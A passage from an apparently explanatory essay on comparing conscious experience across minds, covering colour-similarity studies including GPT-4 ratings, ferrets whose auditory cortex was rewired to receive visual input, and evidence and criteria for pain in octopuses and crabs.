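Xu and Kanan found something similar in another set of human judgements, about nine vivid hues evenly spaced around the colour circle. In the simplest geometrical model of colour, these hues form a perfect ring, and every rotation or reflection of the ring is a symmetry. When the researchers gave the algorithm an artificial ring like this, it returned a rotation or reflection with no mismatch in all 300 runs, and letting it search 64 times as long made almost no difference. With the human ratings, longer searches raised the rate of exact matches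 from 62 to 100 per cent. On a scale where 0 means that a rearrangement leaves the table unchanged, rotating the hues scored 0.26 with the human ratings and at most 0.003 in the geometrical model. However, a red–green exchange is more like a reflection than a rotation, and the lowest score the researchers found for any large rearrangement of the human ratings was only 0.085. Human colour judgements are therefore asymmetrical, but some rearrangements come closer to being symmetries than others.

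These results don't allow conclusions about any particular person. If Piantanida's estimate is right, even a group of 426 men would probably include no more than one with pseudonormal vision, and his ratings would barely affect the average. A common inversion could also go undetected if it were spread evenly through the population, because two random groups would then contain the same mixture of people. Masafumi Oizumi, who led the work with Naotsugu Tsuchiya, acknowledges in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that "we could not say anything about individual differences". The team plans to match individuals next, which it estimates will take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, or about eight hours at the pace of the original experiment.

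Noisy data alone can't explain the failed match between typical and colour-blind groups, because colour-blind groups matched each other very well. In one representative example, the tables for a typical group and a colour-blind group had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups. Colour-blind subjects used a slightly different version of the task, with answers numbered from −4 to +4 instead of 0 to 7, which slightly complicates the comparison. The most likely explanation for the failure is that reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind structure and far apart in the typical one. The algorithm failed for nearly all the colours, including blues and yellows, but it would be rash to infer that the sky looks different to a red–green-blind person, because a difference in one region of the structure can be enough to disrupt the match everywhere.

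The researchers conjecture that if two people's structures do not map exactly onto each other, their experiences must differ. This seems too strong, because ratings reflect attention, memory and how people use a scale as well as experience. Even two groups of typical subjects did not match exactly.

### Children and adults

People might agree in their ratings because they have learned the same facts about colour. Most adults know that orange is between red and yellow, and someone who knew this could rate the three colours sensibly without thinking about how they look. Kawakita and colleagues accept that conceptual knowledge may affect similarity judgements. Young children have less of this knowledge, so their ratings are a useful check on whether it explains the agreement.

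Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues asked Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults to judge how similar nine colours were to one another. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that they chose among four answers, from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", on a touch panel or computer, in a task that required very little language. The pattern of similarity ratings was nearly the same across ages and in both countries, though for a few pairs of colours, children's answers gradually grew closer to adults' with age. Moriguchi was surprised at how consistent the pattern was, given how much children's understanding of colour names changes over those years. If the names were responsible for the ratings, the ratings should have changed too.

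Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argue that even the small age differences may be illusory. They simulated each child by adding noise to the ratings of a randomly chosen adult. For example, they replaced 20 per cent of a simulated three-year-old's answers with random ones, and 5 per cent of a simulated twelve-year-old's. The simulated children showed the same trends as the real ones. This happens because younger children make more mistakes, and when a pair of colours belongs at one end of a four-point scale, mistakes can only push the average towards the middle. If anything, the criticism helps the study's main finding, since it removes the only evidence that colours relate to one another differently for children. Moriguchi's team published a reply defending the similarity between children and adults.

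More fundamentally, Bosten and Franklin also argue that similarity ratings can't isolate anything specific to qualia, because models of basic colour signals in the visual system can already account for the ratings well. Two people whose eyes send similar signals will tend to give similar ratings, and they might do so even if the signals led to different experiences. One can reply that colour experience presumably depends on those signals too, but this reply relies on a claim about the mechanism, not on the ratings alone.

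The children's study is also weaker than the 93-colour study in one respect. A central analysis correlated each participant's ratings with the adult average, label by label. A high correlation shows that the ratings fit well when every colour is matched with itself, but not that every other matching would fit worse. With nine colours, whether the other matchings fit worse depends a good deal on which nine are used.

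### Matching people with language models

A language model can rate how similar colours are without ever having seen one. For *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024), much the same team had OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of every pair of the 93 colours. The prompts identified each colour by its hex code, the six-character string that web designers use, such as FF0000 for pure red.

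For comparison, the researchers calculated distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. RGB describes a colour by the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen emits. Colour scientists designed LAB so that distances in it would roughly correspond to the differences people see. The table compares each set of distances or ratings with the ratings of people with typical colour vision. The matching rate expected by chance is again about 1.1 per cent.

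| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation, label by label | First-place matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's score is far above the 51 per cent that two groups of typical people achieved with each other, but the scores come from different amounts of data. The comparisons between human groups used about 9,600 ratings from each group, or roughly two for every pair of colours. GPT-4 was compared with the averages of all the typical subjects, which contain much less noise. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that its colour judgements are closer to people's than people's are to each other's.

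LAB's distances are meant to approximate the colour differences people see, and its correlation with human ratings was nearly as high as GPT-4's. Yet the algorithm matched LAB to the human ratings at a rate near chance. Two structures can therefore be alike in most respects even when the matching rate is near chance.

When the researchers showed coloured patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, they got a similar result, with a slightly lower matching rate. OpenAI has since replaced all these models many times, so the 2023 figures can't be assumed to hold for current ones. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) uses the same method to compare people with models that handle both text and images, but studies emotions evoked by videos instead of colours. Before matching, the researchers adjusted the two sets of similarities to have the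 same overall distribution. This sensibly removes differences in how people and models use a scale, but it also removes any sign that one side's emotions might be fainter throughout. Such a match could therefore at most be evidence about how feelings relate to one another, not about how intense they are.

Xu and Kanan took 93 sets of internal representations from 12 models that process images, most of them older than GPT-4. They split each set in half and matched the two halves, so they knew the right answer in advance. The match went badly wrong 75 per cent of the time with nine evenly spaced hues, but only 2 per cent of the time with nine colours chosen to avoid symmetries. The second group of colours also made the models look much more alike. Many of the apparent differences between them had come from a poor choice of colours, and the same error could easily occur in a comparison between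 people and a newer language model.

GPT-4's 91 per cent match should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether it has colour experiences like ours. GPT-4 was trained to predict what people write, using a huge amount of human writing that included descriptions of colours, advice on combining them and tables of hex codes. We should therefore expect it to give human-like ratings whether it has colour experiences like ours, quite different ones, or none. A colour-blind designer who had spent years with colour manuals might also do well on the task if he worked from hex codes, but we would not conclude that he could now see red.

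Kawakita and colleagues present the study as a test of how well language models can infer human perception, and for that purpose 91 per cent is impressive. In their 2025 paper, they cite the study as an example of why a structural match isn't enough. They explicitly do not claim that language models are conscious or have experiences equivalent to ours.

The same match would be more interesting if the stranger at the stove had never learned anything from humans. If it still arranged the 93 colours as we do, it could not have copied the arrangement from us. There might still be other explanations, such as eyes with the same three pigments as ours. But to rule out copying, we only need to know how the stranger learned, and we can find that out without knowing what its experiences are made of.

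### Whether relations fix the experience

The relational view holds that an experience's relations to other experiences make it the experience it is. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes a version that defines the redness of red by facts such as its being more like the orangeness of orange than the blueness of blue. If the view is correct, a full match between two people's colour structures is enough for them to have the same colour experiences. Kawakita and colleagues more cautiously treat a match as necessary for having the same experiences, and say that other conditions may also be needed.

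In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects to the stronger view, that everyone sees the same colours. He attributes this view to the researchers, which is unfair to their paper, although some press coverage invited that reading. Allen thinks that two people's colour experiences could have the same structure even if every colour looked different to one than to the other. He also suggests that we can imagine someone who talks and acts like everyone else but has no experiences. He mentions that language models produce human-like colour structures too, and that it doesn't follow that they see anything.

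His remark that one difference in a structure changes the relations throughout it raises a further difficulty. Taken strictly, the relational view implies that a red–green-blind person's blue differs from other people's because it is related to a different red. It also implies that no two people share a colour experience, since no two fill in exactly the same table. A defender of the view has to say that sameness is a matter of degree, and that the colour-blind person's blue is very nearly the same as other people's. The matching rates measure these degrees only crudely, as the LAB result shows.

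Symmetry is also a problem for the view. In the second three-colour table, A and C have the same pattern of relations, but the person who rates them finds them more different than any other pair. So the relations cannot be what makes A a different experience from C. A relational theorist can accept this and say that when two people have such a structure, there is no fact about whether one person's A matches the other's A or C. Human colour space may be asymmetric enough to avoid the problem, but the colour space of a simpler creature, or of the android that Block describes, might not be.

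The relational view cannot rule out that someone has no experiences at all, and its defenders should concede this. Experiences can be related only if they exist, so if a being feels nothing, its similarity table describes only relations between its answers. If we assume that a being has colour experiences, we can use the view to work out which ones it has. That is enough for comparing two human beings, because nobody seriously doubts that the other person sees something. But it doesn't settle whether GPT-4 or the stranger has any experiences, which is the question people most want answered.

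There is a better reply to Allen's other possibility, that all the qualities differ while the structure stays the same. A person learns that two of her own experiences differ in quality by comparing them and finding that one is, say, redder, warmer, or closer to a sunset she remembers. Allen needs a difference between two people that no such comparison by either of them could reveal. Kawakita and colleagues suggest extending the tables to other senses by also having subjects compare colours with sounds, and each added relation leaves fewer rearrangements that would preserve them all. If colour space has no symmetries left, the qualities can differ only in the way the scrambling theorem allows. One person's experiences would have to be rearranged, and the way he turns experiences into judgements would have to differ from ours so as to cancel the rearrangement exactly. For two people with similar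 brains, this would be an extraordinary coincidence, and we can reasonably dismiss it.

However, the reply depends on the brains being similar. We think a cancelling difference between people is unlikely because we expect experience to lead to judgement in much the same way in every human being. We have no such expectation about the stranger. Its experiences, if it has any, may lead to its judgements by an entirely different route, so we cannot say that different experiences would produce a table like ours only by coincidence.

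## Ferrets whose hearing cortex was connected to their eyes

We trust colour comparisons between two people partly because their brains are alike. We could avoid relying on that similarity by finding one animal that receives light through two different pathways and having it compare the two. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) created such ferrets by operating on them soon after birth.

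In an ordinary ferret, signals from the eyes pass through the visual thalamus, part of a relay station deep in the brain, to the visual cortex. Signals from the ears pass through the auditory thalamus to the auditory cortex. Many scientists thought that each of these areas of cortex was permanently tied to one sense. Georgia State University, where Sarah Pallas, one of the experimenters, later had a laboratory, calls this idea "labeled lines". If it is right, activity in the auditory cortex should always produce a sensation of sound, whatever causes the activity. The idea fits well with the fact that people see flashes when they press gently on a closed eyelid, although no light has entered the eye.

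### Leading light into the auditory cortex

The surgery works because a newborn ferret's nerve fibres are still growing. For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth. They destroyed the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the auditory thalamus off from its usual input. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus. The surgery left the connection from the auditory thalamus to the auditory cortex intact, so the auditory cortex now received signals from the eyes.

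Sharma and colleagues operated on both sides of the brain to study the cortex itself. In a companion experiment on behaviour, also published in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Pallas and Sur rewired only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere processes the opposite half of the visual field, so these ferrets had a normal visual pathway for one half and a rewired pathway for the other.

The experimenters taught the ferrets to tell lights from sounds by rewarding them on one side after a light and on the other side after a sound (Bioprocess Online, 2000). During training, the lights appeared only where the normal pathway could process them. In the test, a light appeared in the other half of the visual field. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that a ferret should go to the spout for sounds if the new stimulus seemed to it most like a sound, and to the spout for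 lights if it seemed most like a light. The ferrets went to the spout for lights.

A rewired hemisphere can keep some of its ordinary visual input, so the experimenters also destroyed the visual thalamus on that side. The animals still treated the light as a light. They lost this ability when the experimenters later removed the rewired auditory cortex, which is good evidence that the signals had been passing through it. The rewired pathway carried some spatial detail as well as the presence of a stimulus. Ferrets could use it to tell coarse stripes from finer ones, although they needed coarser stripes than with the normal pathway.

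Tests of this kind are rare. When we compare two people, an inverted spectrum remains possible because nobody has both people's experiences. Here the same animal has both pathways, and its response groups the new stimulus with either lights or sounds. A person whose neurons were gradually replaced with silicon parts could make a similar comparison. The experimenters need anatomy to know which pathway a light will use, but they don't have to assume which tissue produces visual experience. The most popular assumption about this, labelled lines, led people to expect the opposite result.

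### From sorting to feeling

Even if the ferrets sorted the light by how it felt, having two spouts let them show only which of two familiar kinds of stimulus it was closer to. Someone who knew only apples and bread, and had to class a pear with one or the other, would choose apples, even though pears taste different from apples. Similarly, light through the rewired pathway might look blurred, dim, or unlike anything the ferret saw on its other side, and still be more like a light than a sound.

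The ferrets may also have sorted the rewired signal by something other than how it felt. They had lived with both pathways since birth. A littermate running across a ferret's field of view would have stimulated one pathway and then the other, so the ferret had many opportunities to learn that both signals came from the same things. It could then have gone to the spout for lights even if the rewired signal felt like a noise.

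The odds formula shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ferret would choose the light spout 90 times in 100 if rewired light felt like light to it, and 20 times in 100 if it felt like sound. Choosing the light spout would then multiply the odds of "feels like light" by 4.5. But a ferret that heard the light might choose the light spout 85 times in 100 if it had also learned what usually caused that sensation, and then the odds would hardly change. The true figure for such a ferret is probably between 20 and 85. It would have had to ignore the sensation's obvious likeness to the sounds that had just been earning it rewards at the other spout, and this is not usually easy for animals. But nobody has measured how much a lifetime of learning could help.

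It is also possible that the ferret felt nothing. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can guess correctly about lights they say they do not see, a condition called blindsight. A ferret with blindsight might also go to the light spout. A third spout that gave a reward on trials when nothing appeared would let such a ferret classify the light as a blank.

In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, the philosophers Hurley and Noë report a related doubt from Ned Block. The surgery changed what the auditory cortex does and what its activity represents, but it may not have changed the quality of the experience that goes with that activity. This doubt is hard to answer with ferrets, because any behaviour they show will be further evidence about what the cortex does.

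Behaviour could still provide evidence of a difference between the pathways, since the choice of spout was only one of many comparisons the animals could have made. Later work in Sur's laboratory found that animals learn about a frightening visual cue differently when the visual input goes through the auditory pathway. Animals may therefore treat two stimuli alike in one task and differently in another. This need not mean that the rewired light sounds like something, since the auditory pathway might pass on alarms faster, whatever they feel like.

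### How much like visual cortex it became

The rewired cortex is where a ferret normally has its auditory cortex, but its organization changed. Roe, Pallas and colleagues had already found, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, that it contained a map of the retina. Normal auditory cortex instead contains a map of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sounds by frequency. The change is considerable, because positions on the retina vary in two dimensions and sound frequency varies in only one.

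Sharma and colleagues looked for a more detailed similarity. Many cells in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Cells that prefer the same angle form groups, and in places the groups meet around a point like the blades of a pinwheel. The researchers showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones, and imaged the cortex as it responded. They also recorded from single cells and injected a tracer that travels back along nerve fibres, to see which patches of cortex were connected to the injection site.

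| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual response |
| Average firing rate of recorded cells (spikes per second) | 14.2 | 13.7 | Not recorded |
| Connected patches per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |

Cells in the rewired cortex were just as selective about angle as cells in normal visual cortex, but they were arranged less neatly, in larger groups that repeated less regularly. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than the primary visual cortex. In two normal ferrets used as controls, the stripes produced no visual signal in the auditory cortex.

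This likeness makes the ferrets a poor example of multiple realisation. To pass Polger and Shapiro's test, the rewired cortex and normal visual cortex would have to differ in features that matter to seeing. The Brains Blog's *Bird Brains* (2017), which discusses their view, stresses that only some of the variation in nature passes this test. The most obvious difference between the two cortices is their location in the head, which seems to matter as little to seeing as a corkscrew's colour does to pulling corks. In features that do matter, such as the map of the retina and the selectivity for angle, the rewired cortex had become much more like visual cortex. It is less orderly, but the ferrets also see less sharply with it, so it is not doing quite the same job. Shapiro and Polger therefore do not count the ferrets as a case of the same mental state in relevantly different realisers.

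Their argument is persuasive, except perhaps in its last step. According to Sharma and colleagues, the rewired cortex gets most of its input from retinal W cells, while normal visual cortex gets its input from X and Y cells. The loss of sharpness may come from this poorer input and have little to do with how the cortex is arranged. In that case, the less orderly cortex might produce vision of normal sharpness if it had the right signals, and would be a better candidate for a different realiser. Its connections are another candidate. Hurley and Noë mention a 1993 finding that the rewired cortex did not connect to the visual cortex and stayed connected to other auditory areas.

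In *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, Maimon and Hemmo argue that plasticity, the capacity of brains to change their organisation, always draws on mechanisms that the brain's structure already contains. They also argue that cases of plasticity provide no evidence of multiple realisation and even strengthen the theory that mental states are brain states. The first claim seems right about the ferrets, but the second is less secure because two structures can grow by the same mechanism and end up different.

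In a 2009 book, Noë drew a quite different conclusion from Sur's studies, that the character of experience can vary while the neural activity underlying it stays the same. The Bounds of Cognition's *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010) objects, citing Sharma and colleagues, that the rewiring changes the internal structure of the auditory cortex. The objection is correct. Nobody has shown that the rewired cortex is active in the way normal auditory cortex is, and there is good evidence that it isn't. Hurley and Noë did not make the 2009 claim in their earlier paper. They said explicitly that their view was compatible with experience depending entirely on what happens in the brain.

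The ferret experiments give some reason to think that the kind of experience does not depend on which area of cortex is active. They do not help much with the stranger at the stove, who has no cortex and whose inner workings may not resemble ours at all.

### What people report

Hurley and Noë distinguish two things that can happen when an area of cortex receives input from an unusual source. In cortical dominance, activity in the area produces the same kind of experience as before. In cortical deference, it produces the kind that normally goes with the new input. If the lines were labelled, meaning that each area always produced the same kind of experience, only dominance would occur.

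Phantom limbs are their main example of dominance. The areas of cortex that respond to touch on the face and arm are adjacent. After someone loses an arm, signals from the face appear to spread into the area that used to receive signals from the arm. If you then stroke the person's cheek, they may feel the touch on both the cheek and the missing arm. The face's own area still works, which would explain why they feel both. Amputees are also good judges of how similar the phantom touch is to a real touch on the arm, since they remember being touched there and usually still have the other arm.

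Their main human example of deference is touch in people who have been blind from birth or early childhood. When these people read Braille, brain scans show activity in their visual cortex, while in sighted people it becomes less active during touch tasks. Researchers used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse from outside the head briefly disturbs a patch of cortex. When they applied it to the visual cortex of early-blind readers, the readers made mistakes and reported missing dots, extra dots, or dots that made no sense. The same stimulation did not affect touch in sighted people, though it is known to disturb their vision.

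This evidence does not rule out Block's kind of doubt, although Hurley and Noë think it does. The blind readers' fingers and the areas of cortex that normally deal with touch were working throughout, and those areas may have produced all the feeling. The visual cortex may only have been helping to work out the pattern of dots. Disturbing it would then spoil the pattern without showing that its own activity felt like anything. Stimulating the visual cortex while the fingers are idle is a better test. Maurice Ptito and colleagues reported in 2008 that when they did this, some blind Braille readers felt touches on their fingers, whereas sighted people saw flashes. This is much closer to what deference predicts. But someone who has never seen anything cannot say whether a sensation is also a little like seeing, so the amputee is still better placed to make the comparison.

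The age at which people lose their sight seems to matter. One study found activity in the visual cortex during Braille reading in four people blind from birth and in four who became blind later, at an average age of eight and a half. Other researchers found neither activity in the visual cortex nor any effect of TMS on reading in people who had lost their sight at about 14 or 15. Hurley and Noë point out that these late-blind readers are not evidence of dominance, because there is no sign that touch signals were reaching their visual cortex.

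Two neuroscientists, Tamar Makin and John Krakauer, have since challenged the research behind such examples. According to ScienceAlert, they reviewed the classic studies of cortical reorganisation, including the ferret experiment, and concluded that none convincingly met their criteria for reorganisation. They accept that people's behaviour can change impressively after blindness, amputation or a stroke, but dispute the usual explanation. If signals from the face never take over the arm's area, the phantom touch has some other cause and is not an example of dominance. The challenge does less damage to the ferret experiment as a test of experience. Surgeons rerouted the fibres, and the animals made the same choices even if the auditory cortex was using abilities it had all along. Pallas's university similarly says that circuits in different areas of cortex are very alike and use whatever inputs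 are available.

### Whether movement makes the difference

Hurley and Noë consider two simple rules for when each outcome occurs. One is that deference requires input from a different sense, and the other is that it requires the change to happen early in life. Neither rule is enough. Some people with synaesthesia see colours when they hear words, and scans show activity in a colour area of their visual cortex as they listen. If sounds are reaching that area, the input comes from another sense and has probably done so since early childhood, yet the area still produces experiences of colour. Even a rule that fitted every case would itself need an explanation.

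One proposal is that the kind of experience depends on how stimulation changes as one moves. If you blink, what you see changes but what you hear does not. If you turn your head left, what you see shifts right. The ferrets' blinks and eye movements would have affected the signals in the rewired cortex just as they affect ordinary visual signals, so this proposal predicts that the ferrets should see. But the more conventional explanation, that visual signals had given the cortex a visual organisation, predicts the same thing.

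The best evidence for Hurley and Noë's proposal comes from a device that doesn't rewire the brain, so Makin and Krakauer's criticism doesn't apply to it. Paul Bach-y-Rita fitted blind people with a camera that controlled an array of vibrators on the back or thigh. At first they felt only vibrations. After some practice, in a few cases only minutes, they reported objects at a distance from them, some partly hidden behind others. This happened only if they moved the camera themselves; otherwise they went on feeling vibrations on their skin. *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* calls Hurley and Noë's argument from plasticity the "variable neural correlates argument".

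These reports are evidence that the experience came to resemble vision in its structure, since nearer things hid farther ones and things seemed to grow as the user approached. The reports are weaker evidence that the experience came to feel like seeing. A blind person with a cane also becomes aware of the kerb at its tip, and few people would call that seeing. Hurley and Noë themselves allow that a practised user who paid attention might still feel the vibrations on his back. The most useful witness would be someone who had lost his sight as an adult, because he could compare what the camera gave him with his memory of seeing.

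## Octopuses that avoid the place where they were hurt

The rewired ferrets are a weak example of multiple realisation because their auditory cortex came to resemble visual cortex. The octopus, which Hilary Putnam used in 1967 to argue that pain is not a brain state, seems to be a stronger one. His argument requires that octopuses feel pain and that their pain is the same kind as ours. Experiments have since produced a good deal of evidence for the first claim but very little for the second.

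His argument requires that octopuses feel pain and that their pain is the same kind as ours. Experiments have since produced a good deal of evidence for the first claim but very little for the second.

### A nervous system spread through the arms

Schnell, Browning and colleagues estimate in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that an octopus's brain has about 170 million nerve cells, 130 million of them in the optic lobes. The arms contain roughly another 300 million, nearly two-thirds of the total. Only about 140,000 nerve cells carry sensory information from the arms to the central brain, so the brain receives a much reduced version of what the arms detect.

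A severed octopus arm still pulls away from a pinch or from acid, so withdrawal is poor evidence that an octopus feels anything. Evidence of pain has to come from behaviour that involves the brain, particularly learning. An octopus learns with the help of its vertical lobe, which has about 25 million cells and which researchers often compare to the mammalian hippocampus. Nobody has found a direct counterpart of the cerebral cortex in octopuses.

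### What Crook's octopuses did

A lasting state is harder to mistake for a reflex than a flinch is, so in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, Crook (2021) tested whether octopuses would learn to avoid a place where they had spent time after a painful injection. Researchers already used this method, called conditioned place preference, to study lasting pain in mammals.

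Crook tested 29 Bock's pygmy octopuses in a tank with a narrow start box in the middle and a chamber at each end, one with spotted walls and the other with striped walls. On the first day, each octopus explored for 15 minutes, and Crook noted which end chamber it spent more time in. Three never left the start box, so she assigned them a preference at random. On the second day, she gave each octopus two injections in the arms under light sedation. After it recovered from each injection, she shut it in one of the end chambers for 20 minutes. Five or six hours later, it could explore freely again.

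The injections contained dilute acetic acid, saline or lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Crook always paired the acid with the chamber the octopus had preferred, so any learned dislike had to overcome an existing preference. Each of the four groups had seven or eight animals. In the table, p is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had made no difference.

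| First injection, then chamber | Second injection, then chamber | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Saline, less-liked chamber | Saline, preferred chamber | No clear change (p = 0.19) |
| Saline, less-liked chamber | Acid, preferred chamber | Away from the acid chamber (p = 0.003) |
| Acid, preferred chamber | Lidocaine, less-liked chamber | Towards the lidocaine chamber (p = 0.005) |
| Saline, preferred chamber | Lidocaine, less-liked chamber | No clear change (p = 0.51) |

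The saline groups control for sedation, needles and confinement, any of which might have made the octopuses avoid a chamber. The last group also suggests that octopuses don't find lidocaine pleasant in itself, since they came to prefer the lidocaine chamber only if they had first had acid. Crook gave the injections outside the chambers, and the octopuses didn't enter a chamber until 15 minutes after recovering from sedation. They must therefore have linked the pattern on the walls with some continuing effect of the acid, rather than just with the prick of the needle.

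Every octopus injected with acid groomed the injection site with its beak for the full 20 minutes and stripped off a small patch of skin. The other octopuses groomed briefly or not at all. Crook also recorded from the nerves that join the arms to the brain, using tissue from octopuses she had killed. Acid in an arm produced activity in these nerves for more than half an hour, and lidocaine at the same spot quickly stopped it. Signals from the injury therefore travel towards the brain for long enough to explain the learning, but the tissue didn't include the brain, so the recordings can't show what happens to the signals once they reach it.

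Schnell and colleagues point out that the experiment lacks a control group. Octopuses in the third group received acid in one chamber and then lidocaine in the other, and they came to prefer the lidocaine chamber. They may have valued the relief, or they may just have been avoiding the acid chamber, which would leave them spending more time in the other because the tank had only two end chambers. To separate these explanations, another group would need to receive acid and then saline instead of lidocaine. If those octopuses preferred the second chamber just as strongly, the preference would not be due to relief. The experiment is therefore good evidence that octopuses avoid a place where acid has hurt them, but weaker evidence that they seek relief.

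### Eight criteria for sentience

In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), Birch and several colleagues proposed eight criteria for judging whether an animal is sentient, meaning that it can have feelings. The report informed the British government's decision to extend an animal welfare bill to octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Schnell and colleagues, including Birch, later applied the criteria to evidence published up to 2024. The last column of the table shows how confident they are that octopuses meet each criterion.

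| Criterion | What one has to examine | Confidence for octopuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | Anatomy and nerve activity | Very high |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Anatomy and nerve activity | Very high |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the receptors to those regions | Anatomy and nerve activity | High |
| 4. Responses to harm that change with painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals | Behaviour and the action of drugs | High |
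| 5. Flexible trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward | Behaviour | Medium |
| 6. Protection of the injured part that goes beyond reflex | Behaviour | Very high |
| 7. Learning about harm that goes beyond simple conditioning | Behaviour | Very high |
| 8. Valuing pain relief when injured | Behaviour, with a suitable drug | Medium |

According to their abstract, octopuses meet seven criteria, but the individual verdicts give only six with high or very high confidence. The count matters less than the reasons behind it. No single criterion is supposed to be conclusive, and a low score usually means that nobody has done the right experiment. For example, octopuses stop attacking hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones, which looks like a trade-off between food and pain, but nobody has tested whether they would accept more stings for a better meal.

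Researchers have applied the same criteria to crustaceans. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* reports high or very high confidence that true crabs meet five of them, and high confidence that lobsters, crayfish and the group that includes hermit crabs meet three. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) report that acid in one leg made crabs rub the leg and hold it off the floor, and that some crabs cast it off. Morphine changed their behaviour in other ways but did not reduce their response to the acid.

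The morphine result shows why applying criterion 4 requires knowledge of mechanism. A crab that felt no pain might behave exactly like a crab whose pain morphine could not relieve. Telling them apart would require knowing whether morphine acts on crabs as it does on mammals. Barr and Elwood conclude that morphine is not a painkiller for crabs, and they count the attention to the leg as evidence of pain. Criterion 8 is less vulnerable because lidocaine's appeal can be tested without a theory of how it works. The choices of the octopuses in Crook's saline group are evidence that lidocaine doesn't attract uninjured octopuses, and the control group missing from her study would test whether it attracts injured ones.

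### Whether behaviour could be enough

Suppose the stranger at the stove nurses its burnt hand and learns to keep away from the kitchen. It will put up with a small burn for a large reward but not for a small reward, and it will go without food to reach an ointment that soothes the hand. It meets all four behavioural criteria. It fails the second and third criteria, which are anatomical, because it has no brain or nerves, but counting this against it would mean assuming that only brains and nerves can produce pain. One could rewrite these two criteria to cover any part that combines information from different senses. But someone would then have to open the stranger up to look for such a part, and would need a reason to think the part mattered for feeling.

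The behavioural criteria also depend on the assumption that a task which requires awareness in humans requires it in octopuses. Schnell and colleagues give extra weight to kinds of learning that seem to go with awareness in humans, such as connecting two events separated by a gap in time. We know about this link because people can say what they noticed. An octopus might be able to do the same task without awareness. The assumption isn't about any particular tissue, though, so the evidence still counts as mechanism-independent.

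Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, accept behaviour as part of the evidence but deny that similar behaviour alone establishes similar experience. They also report a stricter view, from Arshavsky, that nobody can infer animal consciousness from behaviour without studying the neural mechanisms. By their own test, a function isn't sufficient evidence of feeling if an artificial system could perform it without any independent evidence that the system felt something. This useful warning applies to anatomy as well. Someone could build a machine with damage sensors connected to a part that combined their signals with others. Sinmez and colleagues themselves say that artificial networks can imitate the chemical signals that spread widely through animal brains. A critic of behavioural evidence therefore can't use this test to show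 that anatomical evidence is better.

Anatomy can also be evidence against pain. *Designing Brains for Pain* makes this case using experiments in which researchers removed parts of molluscs' brains. Without the inferior frontal system, the animals still swam away from harmful stimuli and still used sight to learn which objects to avoid after electric shocks. That learning depended on other lobes. The paper argues that pain could cause all these responses only if it arose separately in several regions of one brain, and that this is unlikely. But the escape might have been a reflex that needed no pain, and one region might produce pain and pass the result to others. The experiments do make it less likely that an octopus has a single pain centre in the inferior frontal system.

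### Feeling bad and feeling like human pain

In humans, pain has sensory, cognitive and emotional components, according to *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*. The sensory component includes where the pain is and whether it stings or throbs, and the emotional component is its unpleasantness. Avoiding a chamber is evidence only of the emotional component, since an octopus would presumably avoid a place where it had felt any sufficiently bad sensation. If acid made its arm itch unbearably rather than hurt, the octopus would still groom the arm and benefit from a local anaesthetic.

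The skin-stripping provides some evidence about how the injury feels. In other studies, octopuses groomed an arm for a long time after a crush, pinch or cut, but they didn't strip the skin. Crook suggests that stripping may have evolved to release venom from stings, which octopuses probably get while hunting. If the brain directs this response, it must register the kind of injury as well as its location. The octopus may then feel acid and a pinch differently, just as a person feels a sting differently from a bruise. But the octopus's two sensations need not differ in the same way as ours.

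Researchers could learn more by adapting the ferret experiment. They could train an octopus to enter one chamber after a pinch and another after a harmless but irritating touch, then see which it chooses after acid. By repeating this with many stimuli, they could build a table of which sensations octopuses treat as alike. They could then match it against a table of human judgements, as Kawakita and colleagues did with colours. A good match would be evidence that pain has a similar place among an octopus's bodily sensations and among ours. But, as with the stranger, the process that leads from its sensations to its choices might differ from ours.

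Intensity is no easier to compare across species. If an octopus gave up two crabs to avoid acid but only one to avoid a pinch, we could conclude that it found the acid worse. To compare how bad the acid felt to the octopus with how bad a burn feels to a person, we would also need to know how much the octopus enjoys eating crab.

### How much detail to include

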